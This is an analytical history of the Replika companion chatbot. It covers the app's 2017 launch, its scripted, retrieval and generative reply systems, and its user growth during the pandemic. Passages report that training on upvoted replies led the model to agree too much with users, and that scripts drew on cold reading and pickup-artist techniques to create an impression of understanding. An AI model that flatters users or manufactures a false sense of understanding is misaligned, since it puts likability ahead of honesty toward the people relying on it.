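# Replika's launch in 2017 and its growth through the COVID-19 pandemic

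## From a memorial chatbot to a public app, 2015 to 2017

Replika is a companion chatbot, a smartphone app for long-running personal conversation with a single artificial partner rather than for tasks or information. Luka, a San Francisco company that Eugenia Kuyda co-founded, makes the app and opened it to the general public in November 2017. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) defines companion chatbots more narrowly, as chatbots that run on generative AI, appear as customised, partner-like avatars, and are marketed for friendship, emotional support or romance. That definition fits the Replika of the 2020s better than the original app. In 2017 the app was a text-messaging window with a hatching egg for an icon, and Luka's staff had written many of its lines in advance.

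People had grown attached to far simpler programs half a century earlier. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a professor at MIT, wrote ELIZA, arguably the first chatbot. It imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly hands a patient's statements back as questions. ELIZA did this by picking out keywords and rearranging the user's sentence, so a user who reported feeling sad was asked why. The author Brian Christian told Quartz (2017) that users still told it private things and described the experience as therapeutic, even some who had watched Weizenbaum write the code. Weizenbaum said that very short contact with the program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He took this reaction as a warning and became a public opponent of advances in AI, but Luka later built a product on it.

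### Luka before Replika

The company's first app, also called Luka, was for restaurants. It appeared on 24 February 2015, according to Product Hunt's *Luka*, an entry on a website where people announce new software. A version that booked tables by text message followed three weeks later. It covered only San Francisco at first. A user typed a request and got one suggestion, then another if the first did not appeal. Reviewed's *This AI App Knows Where You're Eating Tonight* noted that Luka could use details from earlier in a conversation, and that a user could resume the conversation after a few hours away.

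By early 2016 Luka was already moving away from errands. In January it released Marfa, a chatbot on the messaging service Telegram billed as a "Best Bot Friend Forever". Kuyda told a conference that July that the average user sent Marfa 45 texts a day, and people shared very personal things with it (VentureBeat, 2016). In March, Kuyda (2016) announced in *Introducing Luka messaging and his fleet of AI friends* that the restaurant bot had grown into a messenger with a collection of bots for news, games and dinner plans. Most of the post advertises convenience, but it ends with a mission "to make Luka your friend."

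Luka built the Roman bot during the same months. Kuyda's closest friend, Roman Mazurenko, died on 28 November 2015 after a car hit him on a visit to Moscow. He had no grave she could visit, and she found herself rereading the thousands of messages they had exchanged. With help from his friends, she collected more than 8,000 lines of his texts, leaving out the most private, as The Daily Beast's *You’ll Never Be Alone Again With This One Weird Chatbot Trick* recounts. Luka's engineers used them to train a neural network, a program that learns statistical patterns from examples, to answer in his manner. In May 2016 the company put the bot into its messenger, where both friends and strangers could write to it.

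Kuyda described the memorial chatbot as a way "to remember my best friend" in Cool Hunting's *Symposium Stockholm 2016* (2016), and did not present it as a prototype. In the same interview, she said she would love "to build a friend for people", one that knew its user very well, but did not know what the end product would be.

Accounts differ on what strangers then wanted from the Roman bot. Kuyda told Quartz that people began emailing Luka to ask for bots of their own, some of themselves and some of a person they had lost. The Daily Beast reported in November 2017 that people did not respond by wanting memorials, and that strangers used the bot as a "confessional booth". The accounts may both be true, since the people who emailed Luka may not have been the ones who confided in the bot. But each account also suited what Luka was offering when it was published, a digital copy of the user in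 the first case and a sympathetic listener in the second. Marfa is better evidence of demand for a confidant, because Kuyda described its users' confidences in July 2016, before Replika's first public listing, although those figures also came from her.

Later summaries often conflate Replika with the Roman bot. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, describes Replika as originally a way to reconnect with a dead loved one, "hence its name". *Companion AI and Ethical Design* repeats a report that Luka launched Replika as a "digital monument" to Kuyda's friend. That monument was the Roman bot, whereas Replika started blank and its name referred to a replica of the living user. Luka did at first imagine memorials among Replika's possible uses, according to Quartz. But by autumn 2017 the company had no plans for a post-mortem function, James Hale reported in the Bustle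 article *This Phone Bot Learns From You To Help You Cope With Loneliness*.

### A release in stages

Sources date Replika's launch to 2016, to March 2017, to August 2017 and to November 2017, and most of them are right about something.

The 2016 date refers to a closed test. A company profile at SVIEF, a Silicon Valley business forum, dates the start of testing to that year, and Replika's first Product Hunt entry is from 7 October 2016. A long magazine article had introduced the Roman bot to a wide audience one day earlier, according to the date in Longreads' *Speak, Memory*. In Diggit Magazine's *Replika*, an early tester describes signing up in early November, evidently of 2016, and then waiting for an invitation code. Replika still had only a few hundred users when a Quartz reporter visited Luka's office in early 2017.

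On 13 March 2017 Luka released Replika on Apple's App Store. Anyone with an iPhone could install it, but new users still needed an invitation to use it, which surprised some people. In the comments under Koen's *Replika*, a Product Hunt entry from July 2017, several people beg for invitations, and one writes, "Uh invite code? Why not mention this first?" Others had a code but never received the text message to verify their phone number.

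The Android version came out at the end of the summer. Apptopia's *Replika*, a page from an app-analytics firm, gives 8 September as the launch date on Google Play, while Nima (2017), in *Being Friends With Yourself*, a student study from the University of Amsterdam, describes the app as publicly available on both stores in late August. Being listed in a store still did not mean that the app was open to everyone.

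Replika opened to the public on 1 November 2017, according to Futurism's *Your New Best Friend*. A comment under Koen's entry reproduces the announcement, which promised that nobody would need invites or codes any more. By then the waiting list had 1.5 million people. Futurism and The Daily Beast both print that number without a source, but Hale credits it to a press release, so all three are probably repeating a single claim by Luka. The number measures interest in the app rather than use, since people joined the list by asking for access and many may never have used it.

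"Launch" can therefore mean March, when the product first appeared in a store, or November, when Luka stopped limiting access. The company's own dates also vary. Replika's *Press & Research* gives 2017 as the founding year but includes a 2026 statement that the company built the first AI companion "ten years ago", which points back to the closed test. November is the more useful starting point for studying the app's growth, because until then the number of invitations limited the number of users.

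### From a copy of the user to a friend who listens

In early 2017, Replika was meant to imitate its user. Luka's FAQ, which a commenter copied under Matthew Straub's Product Hunt entry, *Replika*, described a chatbot that people raise through text conversations and that "learns to talk like you and mimic your personality". Users earned experience points and awards for training it, and could connect their Instagram and Twitter accounts to give it more material.

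According to Quartz, Luka wanted the copy to eventually act as a stand-in that would schedule appointments and find things its owner needed. The American Genius, covering the beta, imagined it running a person's social media or checking in with their mother. None of these features existed yet. The bot asked its user questions, and other people could talk to a version of it in the user's place.

The Quartz reporter Mike Murphy used both for several months. In a "daily session", the app asked him what he had done, what the best part of his day was and what he was looking forward to tomorrow, and had him rate his mood from 1 to 10. Between sessions it asked larger questions, such as when he had been happiest, which days he would like to revisit and what his life would have been like if he had followed a different passion. At first he rated most days at about 4. After a while, he noticed as he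 typed out his day that nothing particularly bad had happened, and his ratings went up. He also started to pick out what had gone well.

Murphy credited the bot's questions with changing how he thought about his days. The bot never told him to think differently, but he began to do so as he answered. His story is plausible, and it resembles what people do with a diary or a therapist, but it is weak evidence that the app improved his mood. He had started during a bad week, when he was sleeping poorly and feeling cynical, and a low mood often recovers by itself.

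The copy, which Murphy called "Mini Mike", impressed him less. It was curt with other people, which Luka's co-founder Philip Dudchuk attributed partly to how the conversation engine worked at the time. Mini Mike treated a colleague and a friend of decades alike, and Murphy worried that it seemed far more depressed than he was. The private side was curious and cheerful and asked about his day. He compared it to a best friend who makes no demands.

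Kuyda's explanation for the change of direction closely matches his experience. She told Futurism that during beta testing, her team began to realize that people were less interested in making digital versions of themselves than in confiding intimate details of their lives to the bot. So the engineers concentrated on an AI that could listen well and ask good questions. By the autumn, the pitch had changed too. "We're trying to create an AI friend for you," she told Hale, one that would help people process their feelings and be less lonely. The team was then working mainly on the journal, which saved the most important moments from each day's conversation.

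She gave no figures for what beta users preferred, and she did not mention another reason to change course. A digital stand-in that handles appointments has to act reliably and identify the person it is dealing with, and mini Mike could not distinguish a colleague from an old friend. A bot that asks how somebody's day went has a much simpler task. User preference and technical limits both favored the shift, so the shift alone cannot show which mattered more to Luka.

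The app changed along with its advertising. In the beta, a user's friends could talk to the user's Replika. Hale found that by autumn 2017 people could talk only to their own, and Futurism described the same rule early the next year. In Nima's study, a man and a woman each used their own Replika account daily for two weeks in October 2017, and both reached level 15 of 50. The man discussed music, films and opinions, and the app saved 128 moments from his chats but gave him no personality badges. The woman talked about her relationship, memories and feelings, and ended with 78 saved moments and seven badges. Nima concluded that Replika rewarded emotional language. Two accounts are too few to establish that, but it would be expected, since Luka was rebuilding the app around confiding.

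The old pitch was still in use on 11 October, three weeks before the general release, when WNYC's *Talking to Myself* (2017) told radio listeners that Replika used what it learned about people "to become you". The opening paragraph of Nima's paper describes Replika as both a friend who is always there and a copy that acts as its user would. Luka later revised the history to give the early product the purpose it acquired afterwards. The SVIEF profile describes the product under test in 2016 as "a personal AI that you teach through text conversations". Altss' *Replika*, from an investor database, has almost the same text but calls the 2016 product "a personal AI friend that helps people deal with loneliness".

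### When the slogans appeared

Kuyda had used the word "friend" for Luka's bots in March 2016, so it was not new in November 2017. It also appears in the first dated tagline that Product Hunt's *ReplikaAI* lists for Replika. The friend's purpose did change during 2017. The better-known phrase, "the AI companion who cares", is Replika's current tagline on Product Hunt, which gives no date for it. The host of The Cognitive Revolution also used it to introduce Kuyda in the podcast episode *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*. The company's latest wording comes from a 2026 summary on Replika's website.

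| Date | Wording | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2016 | "AI friends" (of Luka's earlier bots) | Kuyda |
| 7 October 2016 | "Your AI friend that you teach and grow through conversation" | Product Hunt |
| 21 July 2017 | "Your Ai friend" | Product Hunt |
| 16 April 2019 | "Your AI for mental wellness" | Product Hunt |
| Undated, in use before Kuyda's successor took over in 2025 | "The AI companion who cares" | The Cognitive Revolution |
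| 2026 | "the AI friend to do life with" | Replika |

Someone may have edited the older Product Hunt taglines later, so the exact 2016 wording is uncertain. Kuyda's post and her remark to Hale independently show that she was using "AI friend" in those years. The slogan "the AI companion who cares" most likely dates from between April 2019 and 2025, well after the app's release. Luka was using other taglines in 2016, 2017 and 2019, and the podcast introduced Kuyda as chief executive, a post that Dmytro Klochko has held since 2025.

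## How Replika produced its replies

In its first years, Replika answered messages in three ways. It could send a scripted reply that people had written for that point in a conversation, use a retrieval model to pick the best-fitting line from a stored set, or use a generative model to compose a new reply word by word.

In this invented example, a user writes, "My boss shouted at me today." A script about work might continue with "I'm sorry. What did you want to say back?", and every user who reached that point would get the same words. A retrieval model might choose "Some people should never be managers" from its stored lines because it resembles replies people have given to similar complaints. A generative model might compose a new sentence, such as "Oh no, was it about the late report?", even though there may be no late report.

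### The path of a message

*Building an Emotional conversation with Deep Learning*, a slide deck by Replika's engineers, describes how the parts fitted together. It reports 1.4 million sign-ups, so it must be later than Futurism's article of early 2018, which reported just over 500,000. The engineers organized conversations into "scenarios", each a kind of flowchart that set out which steps could follow one another and which models to use.

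Several smaller programs helped the scenario interpret a message. A parser looked for names and fixed keywords. Classifiers estimated the user's mood, detected negation and recognized when users made statements about themselves. Another model checked whether a message meant the same as one the writers had anticipated, so that "I'm exhausted" could lead to the branch written for "I'm tired" (an invented example). The app could then send the next scripted line or use the retrieval or generative model. The engineers kept response time under 100 milliseconds.

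Replika recognized suicidal thinking by key words and phrases, Futurism reported, and responded with a link or phone number for a crisis hotline. It suggested relaxation exercises to users who only seemed distressed. A keyword rule is fast and predictable, but it cannot identify why somebody is writing about death, and it could miss a person in danger who used other words. One terminally ill user said that her Replika asked where she saw herself in five years. When she answered such questions honestly, she said, she got either suicide hotline links or replies that sounded glib.

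Luka later kept generative models from answering messages about self-harm. Replika's blog post *Creating a safe Replika experience*, written after ChatGPT came out, describes a classifier that detects such messages and a retrieval model that answers them from a curated set of replies. The company did this to "avoid the potential risks of a rogue generated message".

The app also stored facts about its users. Kuyda said in a 2020 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Eugenia Kuyda*, that the neural models had no consistent memory, though they could take some account of phrases the app had learned about a user. The app had to save facts such as a user's job or marital status in a profile, and a script would retrieve them later.

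This simple method could make a strong impression. One user told Futurism that when she complained to her Replika about a coworker, it asked whether she had tried praying for the coworker. She had mentioned a few weeks earlier that she prayed, and the reply felt to her like a "real self-aware moment". A stored fact and a script would have been enough to produce it, as would a stock suggestion about prayer that happened to reach someone religious.

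Luka kept users' conversations as well as their profiles. The engineers' slides list anonymized user logs, with the likes and dislikes users gave to replies, among the models' training data.

### Where the scripts came from

Kuyda told Futurism that the team had consulted Will Kabat-Zinn, a teacher of meditation and Buddhism. They also drew on pickup artists' books for ways to start a conversation and make a person feel good, and on cold reading, the techniques magicians use to convince strangers that they know things about them.

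A companion chatbot's script has to work for a user about whom the app has almost no information. Cold reading helps because it uses statements that feel personal but are true of most people. Some of users' sense of being understood therefore came from a technique for creating that impression. Kuyda was fairly open about this. "Of course Replika doesn't understand anything," she told Fong (2018), in *Emobots*, and described the app as a set of algorithms that together create "a sense of understanding".

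Kuyda said on the podcast that the most important book for Replika was *On Becoming a Person* by Carl Rogers, the psychologist whose method ELIZA had imitated. Rogers thought people changed when somebody accepted them fully and tried to understand them. Kuyda had read and admired Rogers before she realized that ELIZA was meant to make fun of him.

In its early scripts, Replika was always in a good mood and talked only about the user. The team later decided that a friendship had to go both ways, and it wrote conversations in which the bot admitted to its own struggles, asked for help and raised existential questions. A user could easily have mistaken one of these scripted conversations for a spontaneous confession.

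### Picking a stored line

Retrieval made the app more flexible, because a model could search for a suitable reply where the writers had not planned one. *Avoiding Echo-Responses in a Retrieval-Based Conversation System* (Fedorenko, Smetanin and Rodichev, 2017) describes how Luka's engineers built such a model. One neural network turns the user's message into a list of numbers, and a second does the same for each stored reply. The model compares the lists by cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction as vectors, and returns the reply with the highest score. The engineers used 79 million pairs of tweets and replies to train the model to score real pairs high and mismatched ones low.

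The method had an awkward flaw. Messages and their real replies often share a topic, so the model learned to favor similarity, and nothing is more similar to a message than the message itself. To "What is the purpose of living?" it might answer "What is the purpose of existence?" The engineers' solution was to include the user's own message among the wrong answers during training. For each example, the model received a penalty of

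max(0, 0.05 − s(message, real reply) + s(message, wrong reply)),

where s is the similarity score. The penalty disappears only when the real reply beats the wrong one by at least 0.05, so the model had to learn to score echoes lower.

They tested the result on 509 short exchanges from human conversations. The change moved the user's own message from an average position of 0.9 in the ranking, where zero is the top, to 19.43. The person's actual reply was among the top ten candidates 53% of the time, up from 45%. Deleting exact copies of the message scored almost as well on average precision, an overall measure of ranking (0.16, compared with 0.17 for the change), but it left paraphrases in place.

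Some of the chosen lines would have seemed witty or affectionate. The improved model's first choice was "Lust, greed, and corruption" in reply to "What are your strengths?" and "Hey, sweetie" in reply to "Hello".

Scripts and retrieval could only produce lines that were already stored. In a Facebook group where users compared screenshots, some complained that different bots asked the same questions, gave the same answers and sent the same memes. Futurism attributed the repetition partly to the limited number of phrases and memes in the app. Retrieval is limited by the size of its collection. If two people send the same message and the model chooses from the same lines, it will rank the same line first unless something else in their conversations changes the ranking. A user talking to a single Replika might never notice, because a stock line looks personal to someone who sees it only once.

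### CakeChat

A generative model does not have this limit. In early 2018 Luka published the code for one of its own, CakeChat, for other developers to use, in an online repository created on 30 January (lukalabs, *CakeChat*, 2018). Artem Rodichev, one of CakeChat's developers, wrote in Product Hunt's *CakeChat* that the system consisted purely of neural networks and that its "key ingredient" was emotional conditioning, in which a chosen emotion influences the wording of the reply.

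The training data came from about 50 million Twitter dialogues. The developers removed links, retweets and messages longer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). A classifier then labeled every message as neutral, joy, anger, sadness or fear, and the model learned how people's replies differed between labels.

To get a reply, a developer sends CakeChat the latest messages in a conversation and one of the five labels. The model encodes each message and combines the encodings into a summary of the conversation. It then writes a reply one token at a time, and the label influences what it writes. In the documentation's example, a short exchange of greetings ending in "How are you?" and the label "joy" produce the reply "I'm fine!"

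Kuyda told Fong that CakeChat was the part of Replika "responsible for empathy", which is a generous description of the published code. The code matches the tone of a reply to an emotion label, but it does not work out what a user is feeling or which emotion would help. Whoever runs it supplies the label, and the default is "neutral". Inside Replika, the app's emotion classifiers probably supplied the label for the system to match, since the engineers' slides describe a generative model that took the user's emotional state into account.

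Kuyda also spoke to Fong about algorithms that could "remember all the context, all the previous conversation turns". According to lukalabs's original documentation, CakeChat used at most three previous messages. On the podcast two years later, she described Replika as relying mostly on scripts for memory, which is much closer to what the code could do.

### How much of the conversation was scripted

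In March 2018, Kuyda told Fong that about 50% of conversation with Replika was unscripted and came from neural networks. She expected that share to reach 90% by the end of the year. Her later accounts give a different impression. On the podcast in 2020, she said that most of Replika had been scripted "for a very long time", with a retrieval model as the fallback. In 2023, she told The Cognitive Revolution that the product had once been 90% scripts and retrieval and 10% generative AI.

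The 50% and 90% figures could both be correct, because a retrieval model is a neural network even though it picks from existing lines. For example, half of the replies in early 2018 may have been scripted, with 40% retrieved and 10% generated. That split is a guess, since Kuyda did not date the later figure, but it shows that replies could be called "unscripted" even if the app wrote few of them itself.

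Other parts of her accounts are harder to reconcile. She told Fong that the neural conversations of 2018 were "not pre-written or scripted in any way", which cannot be true of retrieval. On the podcast, she said the early generative models were too poor to put into production, but the engineers' slides show one being used for small talk and in two features called "Cake mode" and "TV mode". She may have meant that it was not used in most ordinary conversation.

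Her forecast of 90% looks wrong if it meant generated replies, because in 2023, five years later, she gave 90% as the generative share at that time. If the forecast included retrieval, Luka may have come closer, but it is unlikely to have reached 90% in 2018, since she said that scripts dominated for a very long time. The later accounts are more credible on this point because in March 2018 she was promoting a system still in development, while in 2023 she was describing how limited it had been. Around Replika's public launch, users were mostly reading lines written by people.

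### GPT-3 and its replacement

The balance began to shift with transformers, a newer type of neural network that handles long stretches of text better. Kuyda said on the podcast that transformers first improved retrieval. GPT-2, a transformer from OpenAI, then made generated replies good enough to use. In 2020 Luka got early access to its much larger successor, GPT-3, through a beta test of OpenAI's API, a paid service that lets other companies' software send text to the model.

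By the time of the podcast that year, about one in five of Replika's replies came from GPT-3. Another model chose which reply to send from the best candidates produced by several systems. Kuyda said that GPT-3 had raised Luka's main metric, the share of conversations that made people feel better, by three or four percentage points.

In a Russian-language talk, *Как мы отказались от OpenAI API* ("How we gave up the OpenAI API"), the engineer Denis Fedorenko, who had worked on the retrieval paper and CakeChat, described how Replika then used GPT-3. GPT-3 continues whatever text it receives, so the engineers had to present a chat as an unfinished document. Their sample prompt introduces a dialog between two people, lists the previous messages under the labels "Person A" and "Person B", and ends with the label of the person due to speak. GPT-3's continuation becomes the reply.

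This gave Luka excellent replies from a model that OpenAI ran and maintained. But Luka had to pay for the service and comply with OpenAI's terms of use, and its engineers could not experiment on the model directly. They decided to build a replacement that would be at least as good, could handle the app's traffic and could be trained on limited hardware.

Replika's developers started with GPT-2, which anyone could download, and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on Twitter dialogues. They tried versions with 117 million, 345 million and 774 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and compared them by upvote ratio, the share of rated replies that users had marked as good.

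Luka had kept the replies GPT-3 produced while the company was renting it, and knew which ones users had upvoted. Its engineers then trained the 774-million-parameter model on the upvoted replies. They later did the same with a 1.5-billion-parameter version, which needed graphics processors with at least 32 gigabytes of memory. The commentator Alan D. Thompson noted that Replika was using this size in February 2022, and that it was less than 1% the size of GPT-3.

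A small model was much easier to run at Replika's scale. The system had to handle 200 requests a second and write ten candidate replies for each, or 2,000 a second. The engineers varied the number of candidates with the traffic and limited the model's input and output to 100 tokens, which Fedorenko considered enough. That is enough for a chatty reply, but as input it holds only the last few messages, so anything the user had mentioned a week earlier had to come from somewhere else, such as the profile.

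Fedorenko concluded that Luka's model was better than OpenAI's. This may well have been true for the company's purposes, but Luka had trained its model on replies that users had upvoted and then judged it by upvotes. A small model can get more upvotes than GPT-3 even with less knowledge and weaker reasoning. Luka did not give up outside models or scripts for good. Replika's help page now describes a combination of the company's own language models, other companies' models and scripted dialogue.

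### What an upvote rewards

An upvote shows that a reply pleased a user, but not whether it was true, whether it contradicted something the bot had written earlier, or whether it helped the user the next day. Kuyda acknowledged the general problem on the podcast, where she said that short-term improvements could be "pathological" and gave the example of feeling better after a bottle of vodka.

The engineers' slides list millions of messages and thousands of reactions per day, so most replies apparently got no rating. People who rated often would have influenced the model much more than people who just talked, or who disliked the app and left.

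Luka later acknowledged in a blog post on safety that training on upvotes can lead the model to put likability ahead of accuracy. Users upvote replies that agree with them, so the model "may start agreeing too much with users' statements".

The post is about later models, but it probably also applies to the one from Fedorenko's talk, which learned from the same kind of vote. Training only on upvoted replies leaves out those that annoyed people by disagreeing, so it probably made Replika more agreeable. It is harder to tell by how much, because the scripts had been supportive from the start and Fedorenko compared his models by how many upvotes they got, not by how often they agreed with the user.

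## How many people used Replika, and what the figures count

Most published figures for Replika's size came from Luka, usually through an interview, and they do not all count the same thing.

Download figures count installations of the app, so they include people who deleted Replika after five minutes and may count someone twice if they installed it on a second phone. In *Not quite human*, an article for Chatham House's magazine The World Today, Whitehead (2020) wrote that more than two million people had downloaded Replika. In *Getting by in the pandemic with help from (virtual) friends*, an Agence France-Presse report from May 2020, Lever (2020) put the number of people who had "downloaded and tried" the app at more than seven million. On Product Hunt, Kuyda wrote more loosely that over 4 million people had tried it.

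A registered user is an account that somebody created, whether or not they used it again. Fedorenko gave a registered-user figure in his talk on replacing GPT-3. An active user is a person who used the app within a stated recent period, such as a day or a month. The closest figure to an active-user count from these years is in a June 2020 New York Times article, which reported that hundreds of thousands of people used Replika regularly but did not define "regularly".

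| Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2017 | Over 100,000 | Downloads since the March release | Quartz |
| Early 2018 | Over 500,000 | People signed up | Futurism |
| Undated, after early 2018 | 1.4 million | Sign-ups | Slides by Replika's engineers |
| Probably 2018 | Over 2 million | Downloads | Whitehead |
| April 2019 | Over 4 million | People who had tried the app | Kuyda on Product Hunt |
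| April 2020 | 500,000 | Downloads in that month alone | The New York Times |
| May 2020 | Over 7 million | People who had downloaded and tried the app | Lever |
| June 2020 | Hundreds of thousands | Regular users | The New York Times |
| 2021 | Over 10 million | Registered users | Fedorenko |
| 2021 | Over 10 million | Messages per day | Fedorenko |

### Growth before the pandemic

Luka's co-founder Philip Dudchuk told Quartz that Replika had been downloaded 100,000 times when new users still needed an invitation, so some of the people who downloaded it could not yet use it. The 500,000 sign-ups that Futurism reported early the next year better indicate interest in the working product, because anyone could start chatting by then.

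The figure of two million downloads is harder to date. Chatham House's website dates Whitehead's article to 6 February 2020, but she counts the downloads "since its launch in November", as a writer in 2018 would refer to November 2017. Kuyda had also reported over 4 million people by April 2019, so a figure of two million would have been badly out of date in 2020. The article is almost certainly from 2018, apparently from early that year. The website's date may be when someone put an old issue online.

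If Whitehead was writing at the start of February 2018, though, her figure is hard to reconcile with the pandemic surge. Two million downloads in three months is about 670,000 a month, yet the New York Times described the half million downloads in April 2020 as the largest monthly gain in the app's three-year history.

Both figures could be right if the two million included people who had installed the app before November. With no month above 500,000, Replika could have gained at most 1.5 million downloads from November to January, so at least 500,000 would have to date from before then. That is quite possible, given the length of the waiting list. Whitehead may also have written later in 2018, which would spread the downloads over more months. Or the monthly record may have been wrong, perhaps because whoever calculated it omitted the rush after the public launch.

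Growth looks steadier over longer periods. Replika gained nearly 4 million people between November 2017 and mid-April 2019, or about 220,000 a month. Excluding April 2020's half million, Lever's total implies a gain of about 2.5 million from mid-April 2019 to the end of March 2020, also about 220,000 a month.

The close match is partly luck. "Over 4 million" could mean 4.9 million, and "more than seven million" could mean 7.9 million, so the monthly average for the year before April 2020 could be anywhere from about 140,000 to 300,000. Even 140,000 a month is substantial growth for a small company, and nearly all of that year's growth came before the lockdowns. Replika was still much smaller than Xiaoice, Microsoft's companion chatbot in China, which more than 660 million people had talked to by May 2020, according to Lever.

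### The surge of April 2020

The New York Times reported that half a million people downloaded the app in one month at the height of the first lockdowns, and that traffic nearly doubled in the same month. The newspaper gave no source for either figure, and both presumably came from Luka. It also didn't define "traffic", which could mean messages, the number of people opening the app or the time they spent in it. Messages could double without any increase in users if existing users wrote twice as much during lockdown.

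Our Safer Schools (2022), a British online-safety service, later reported a much smaller increase. It wrote in January 2022 that Replika had reached over 10 million users "after seeing a 35% increase during the global pandemic", but did not explain what had increased.

If the 35% refers to the total number of users, it fits the other figures fairly well. A total that grew by 35% to reach 10 million must have started at about 7.4 million, which is close to the AFP figure for May 2020. The 35% would then cover a year or more of growth in users, while the near doubling was in traffic during a single spring. But the same article confuses Replika's origins with those of the Roman bot, so it was probably based on secondhand accounts. The New York Times is the better source for what happened in April.

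Luka adapted the app to the pandemic. "We have added conversations around COVID," Kuyda told Lever. She said these were meant to offer helpful recommendations as well as empathy, but gave no examples of the recommendations. Given how Replika worked at the time, people probably wrote most of this material in advance.

The company also introduced augmented reality that year, which let users see their Replika's avatar in their room through their phone's camera. Kuyda said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the feature came out in "May or something" after testing. She described it as a way to draw people out of text conversations and back to their surroundings, and did not connect it with the pandemic.

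Text chat was free, but in 2020 users had to pay $8 a month to talk to their Replika by voice. The price may have been an obstacle for many. On the podcast, Kuyda said that most users did not have much money, that the app was probably more popular on Android than on iPhones, and that "tons" of users had very old Android phones. The most active users mostly lived in small towns. Neither the New York Times nor AFP reported how many people paid, so the surge in downloads gives little idea of how much Luka earned from it.

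By March 2023, the paid version cost $69.99 a year, according to the Reuters report *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023). Subscribers could call their Replika and designate it as a romantic partner. At the 2020 monthly rate, a year of calls would have cost $96, although Luka may already have offered a cheaper annual plan.

### How many people used it on a given day

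A total of 10 million accounts could belong to an app with millions of daily users or to one that most people had abandoned. The number of messages helps to distinguish these cases. Fedorenko's slides give over 10 million messages a day, and the New York Times reported that regular users sent about 70 a day each, on average. Dividing one by the other gives

10,000,000 messages a day ÷ 70 messages per person = about 143,000 people a day,

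or 1.4% of 10 million accounts.

This estimate assumes that the June 2020 average still held in 2021 and applied to everyone who used the app on a given day. It also assumes that users sent all 10 million messages, but the slides do not show whose messages were counted. If the total includes Replika's own messages, and the bot sent about one reply to each user message, then users sent only about 5 million, and the estimate falls to about 71,000 people, or 0.7% of accounts.

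Correcting other errors would raise the estimate. The average of 70 messages is for regular users, and someone who opened the app for a few minutes would have sent fewer. If the average across everyone was 35, the 10 million messages would have come from about 286,000 people, or 2.9% of accounts. Both of Fedorenko's totals are minimums, since he wrote "over" 10 million for each.

The capacity of Replika's servers is a partial check on whether users sent all 10 million messages a day. That would average 116 messages a second, and the engineers had designed their language model to handle 200 requests a second, which would leave spare capacity for busy hours. But that capacity is also consistent with users sending only 5 million, and some messages got scripted or retrieved replies that did not require the model.

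The New York Times's figures imply more activity. "Hundreds of thousands" means at least 200,000 people, who would send 14 million messages a day at 70 each. The most likely explanation is that regular users did not all write every day, and that 70 was their average on the days they did. For example, if 300,000 people used Replika every other day, about 150,000 would use it on any one day, close to the first estimate.

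Replika therefore probably had between 70,000 and 300,000 daily users in 2021. That would be a small share of its accounts, but those people used the app heavily, writing 70 messages a day, compared with the 45 that Kuyda had reported for Luka's earlier bot Marfa.

### How much of the growth the lockdowns caused

About 500,000 people downloaded Replika in April 2020, about 280,000 more than the 220,000 expected if it had kept growing at its earlier pace. The highest and lowest averages for the previous year give an excess of about 200,000 and 360,000, respectively. The comparison is rough because a yearly average can obscure a rise that had already begun by the winter, and because some countries had locked down in March.

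Most of the excess was probably due to the pandemic. Kuyda told Lever that people were arriving from countries such as France and Italy, which had gone into strict lockdowns in March, even though Replika worked only in English. Use of Woebot, another company's mental-health chatbot, also rose in the same period, which makes a cause specific to Replika less likely. But Woebot had also revised its app for the pandemic, so its increase may have come from the lockdowns, the new COVID material or both.

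Better language models are a weaker explanation for April's downloads. People install an app before reading any of its replies, so better replies affect new downloads mostly through recommendations and publicity, which take time. The timing is also doubtful for GPT-3. *Bots Don’t Need Social Distancing*, a summary of the New York Times report, described Replika's move to that model as recent, and Fedorenko's slides give only the year, 2020, for Luka's entry into the beta test. Augmented reality probably also arrived too late, except for testers.

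Better models could also explain some of the traffic. More varied replies would have given people who had installed the app a reason to keep writing, and the improvements from GPT-2 may already have been in place. Lockdowns also left existing users with more time to chat. The near doubling could have come from new users, existing users writing more, or both, and the published numbers do not separate them.

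April's surge made up only a small part of Replika's growth. Even if the lockdowns caused all half a million downloads that month, those were about 7% of the seven million Replika had reached by early May.

Downloads do not seem to have stayed at half a million a month after April 2020. If they had, the total would have reached about 17 million by the end of 2021, and Luka would probably have advertised a bigger number than "over 10 million". The comparison is loose, because the AFP figure counts downloads and the 2021 figure counts accounts, and some people who install an app never register. The pandemic may also have brought in later users who heard about Replika from people who joined in April, but the published totals do not separate them from other users.

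### Later totals

In 2021, Fedorenko put Replika's registered users at more than 10 million, and Our Safer Schools repeated a figure of that size in January 2022. Some summaries date the 10 million users to January 2023, which is too late if they mean when the app reached that total. The later date probably comes from a document that reused an old number.

Tong reported a much lower number for Reuters in March 2023, writing that Replika had "2 million total users", of whom 250,000 were paying. That cannot be the total if Replika had registered over 10 million users two years earlier. In July, *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts* (Kahn, 2023) also gave 2 million but called them active users, which is almost certainly what Reuters should have called them. It gave the number of paying subscribers as 500,000, twice as many as four months before. Subscriptions may have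 grown that fast, but since the number of active users was unchanged, the company may instead have been counting subscribers differently.

The figure of 2 million active users cannot be directly compared with the estimate of 143,000 a day because the company did not define "active". If it meant people who had opened the app in the past month, many of them would not have used it on any given day. The next year, Kuyda told Hadero (2024), an Associated Press reporter, that Replika had "millions" of active users, but declined to say exactly how many were free users and how many paid.

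Outside estimates suggest a similar gap between installations and use. In 2026, AppGoblin, a site that tracks apps, estimated that the Android version had more than 20 million installs but only about 273,000 monthly active users. Its estimates are crude, and it lists the app's monthly revenue only as "$10K+", so they are useful mainly for showing that installs and active users can differ enormously.

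The company's latest total is more than 42 million. On its website, the company calls them "users", while Ellerton (2026), in *Are Chatbots Better Partners?*, attributes the same number to the company as registered users. The total more plausibly means registered users, which would include accounts from 2017 that nobody has opened in years. If the 2021 figure of just over 10 million was counted the same way, about three quarters of the 42 million were added after the period of Replika's launch and pandemic growth.

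## What users gained and what critics feared

Libby Francola of Houston was 32 when the pandemic sent her neighborhood into quarantine in 2020. Her first serious relationship in five years had just ended, and she felt she had nobody to talk to. Then she saw an online video about Replika. She was skeptical, but the app was free, and she spent a day texting it about her problems and hopes. The next day she paid for voice calls. "I felt my mood change. I felt less depressed," she told the New York Times in June.

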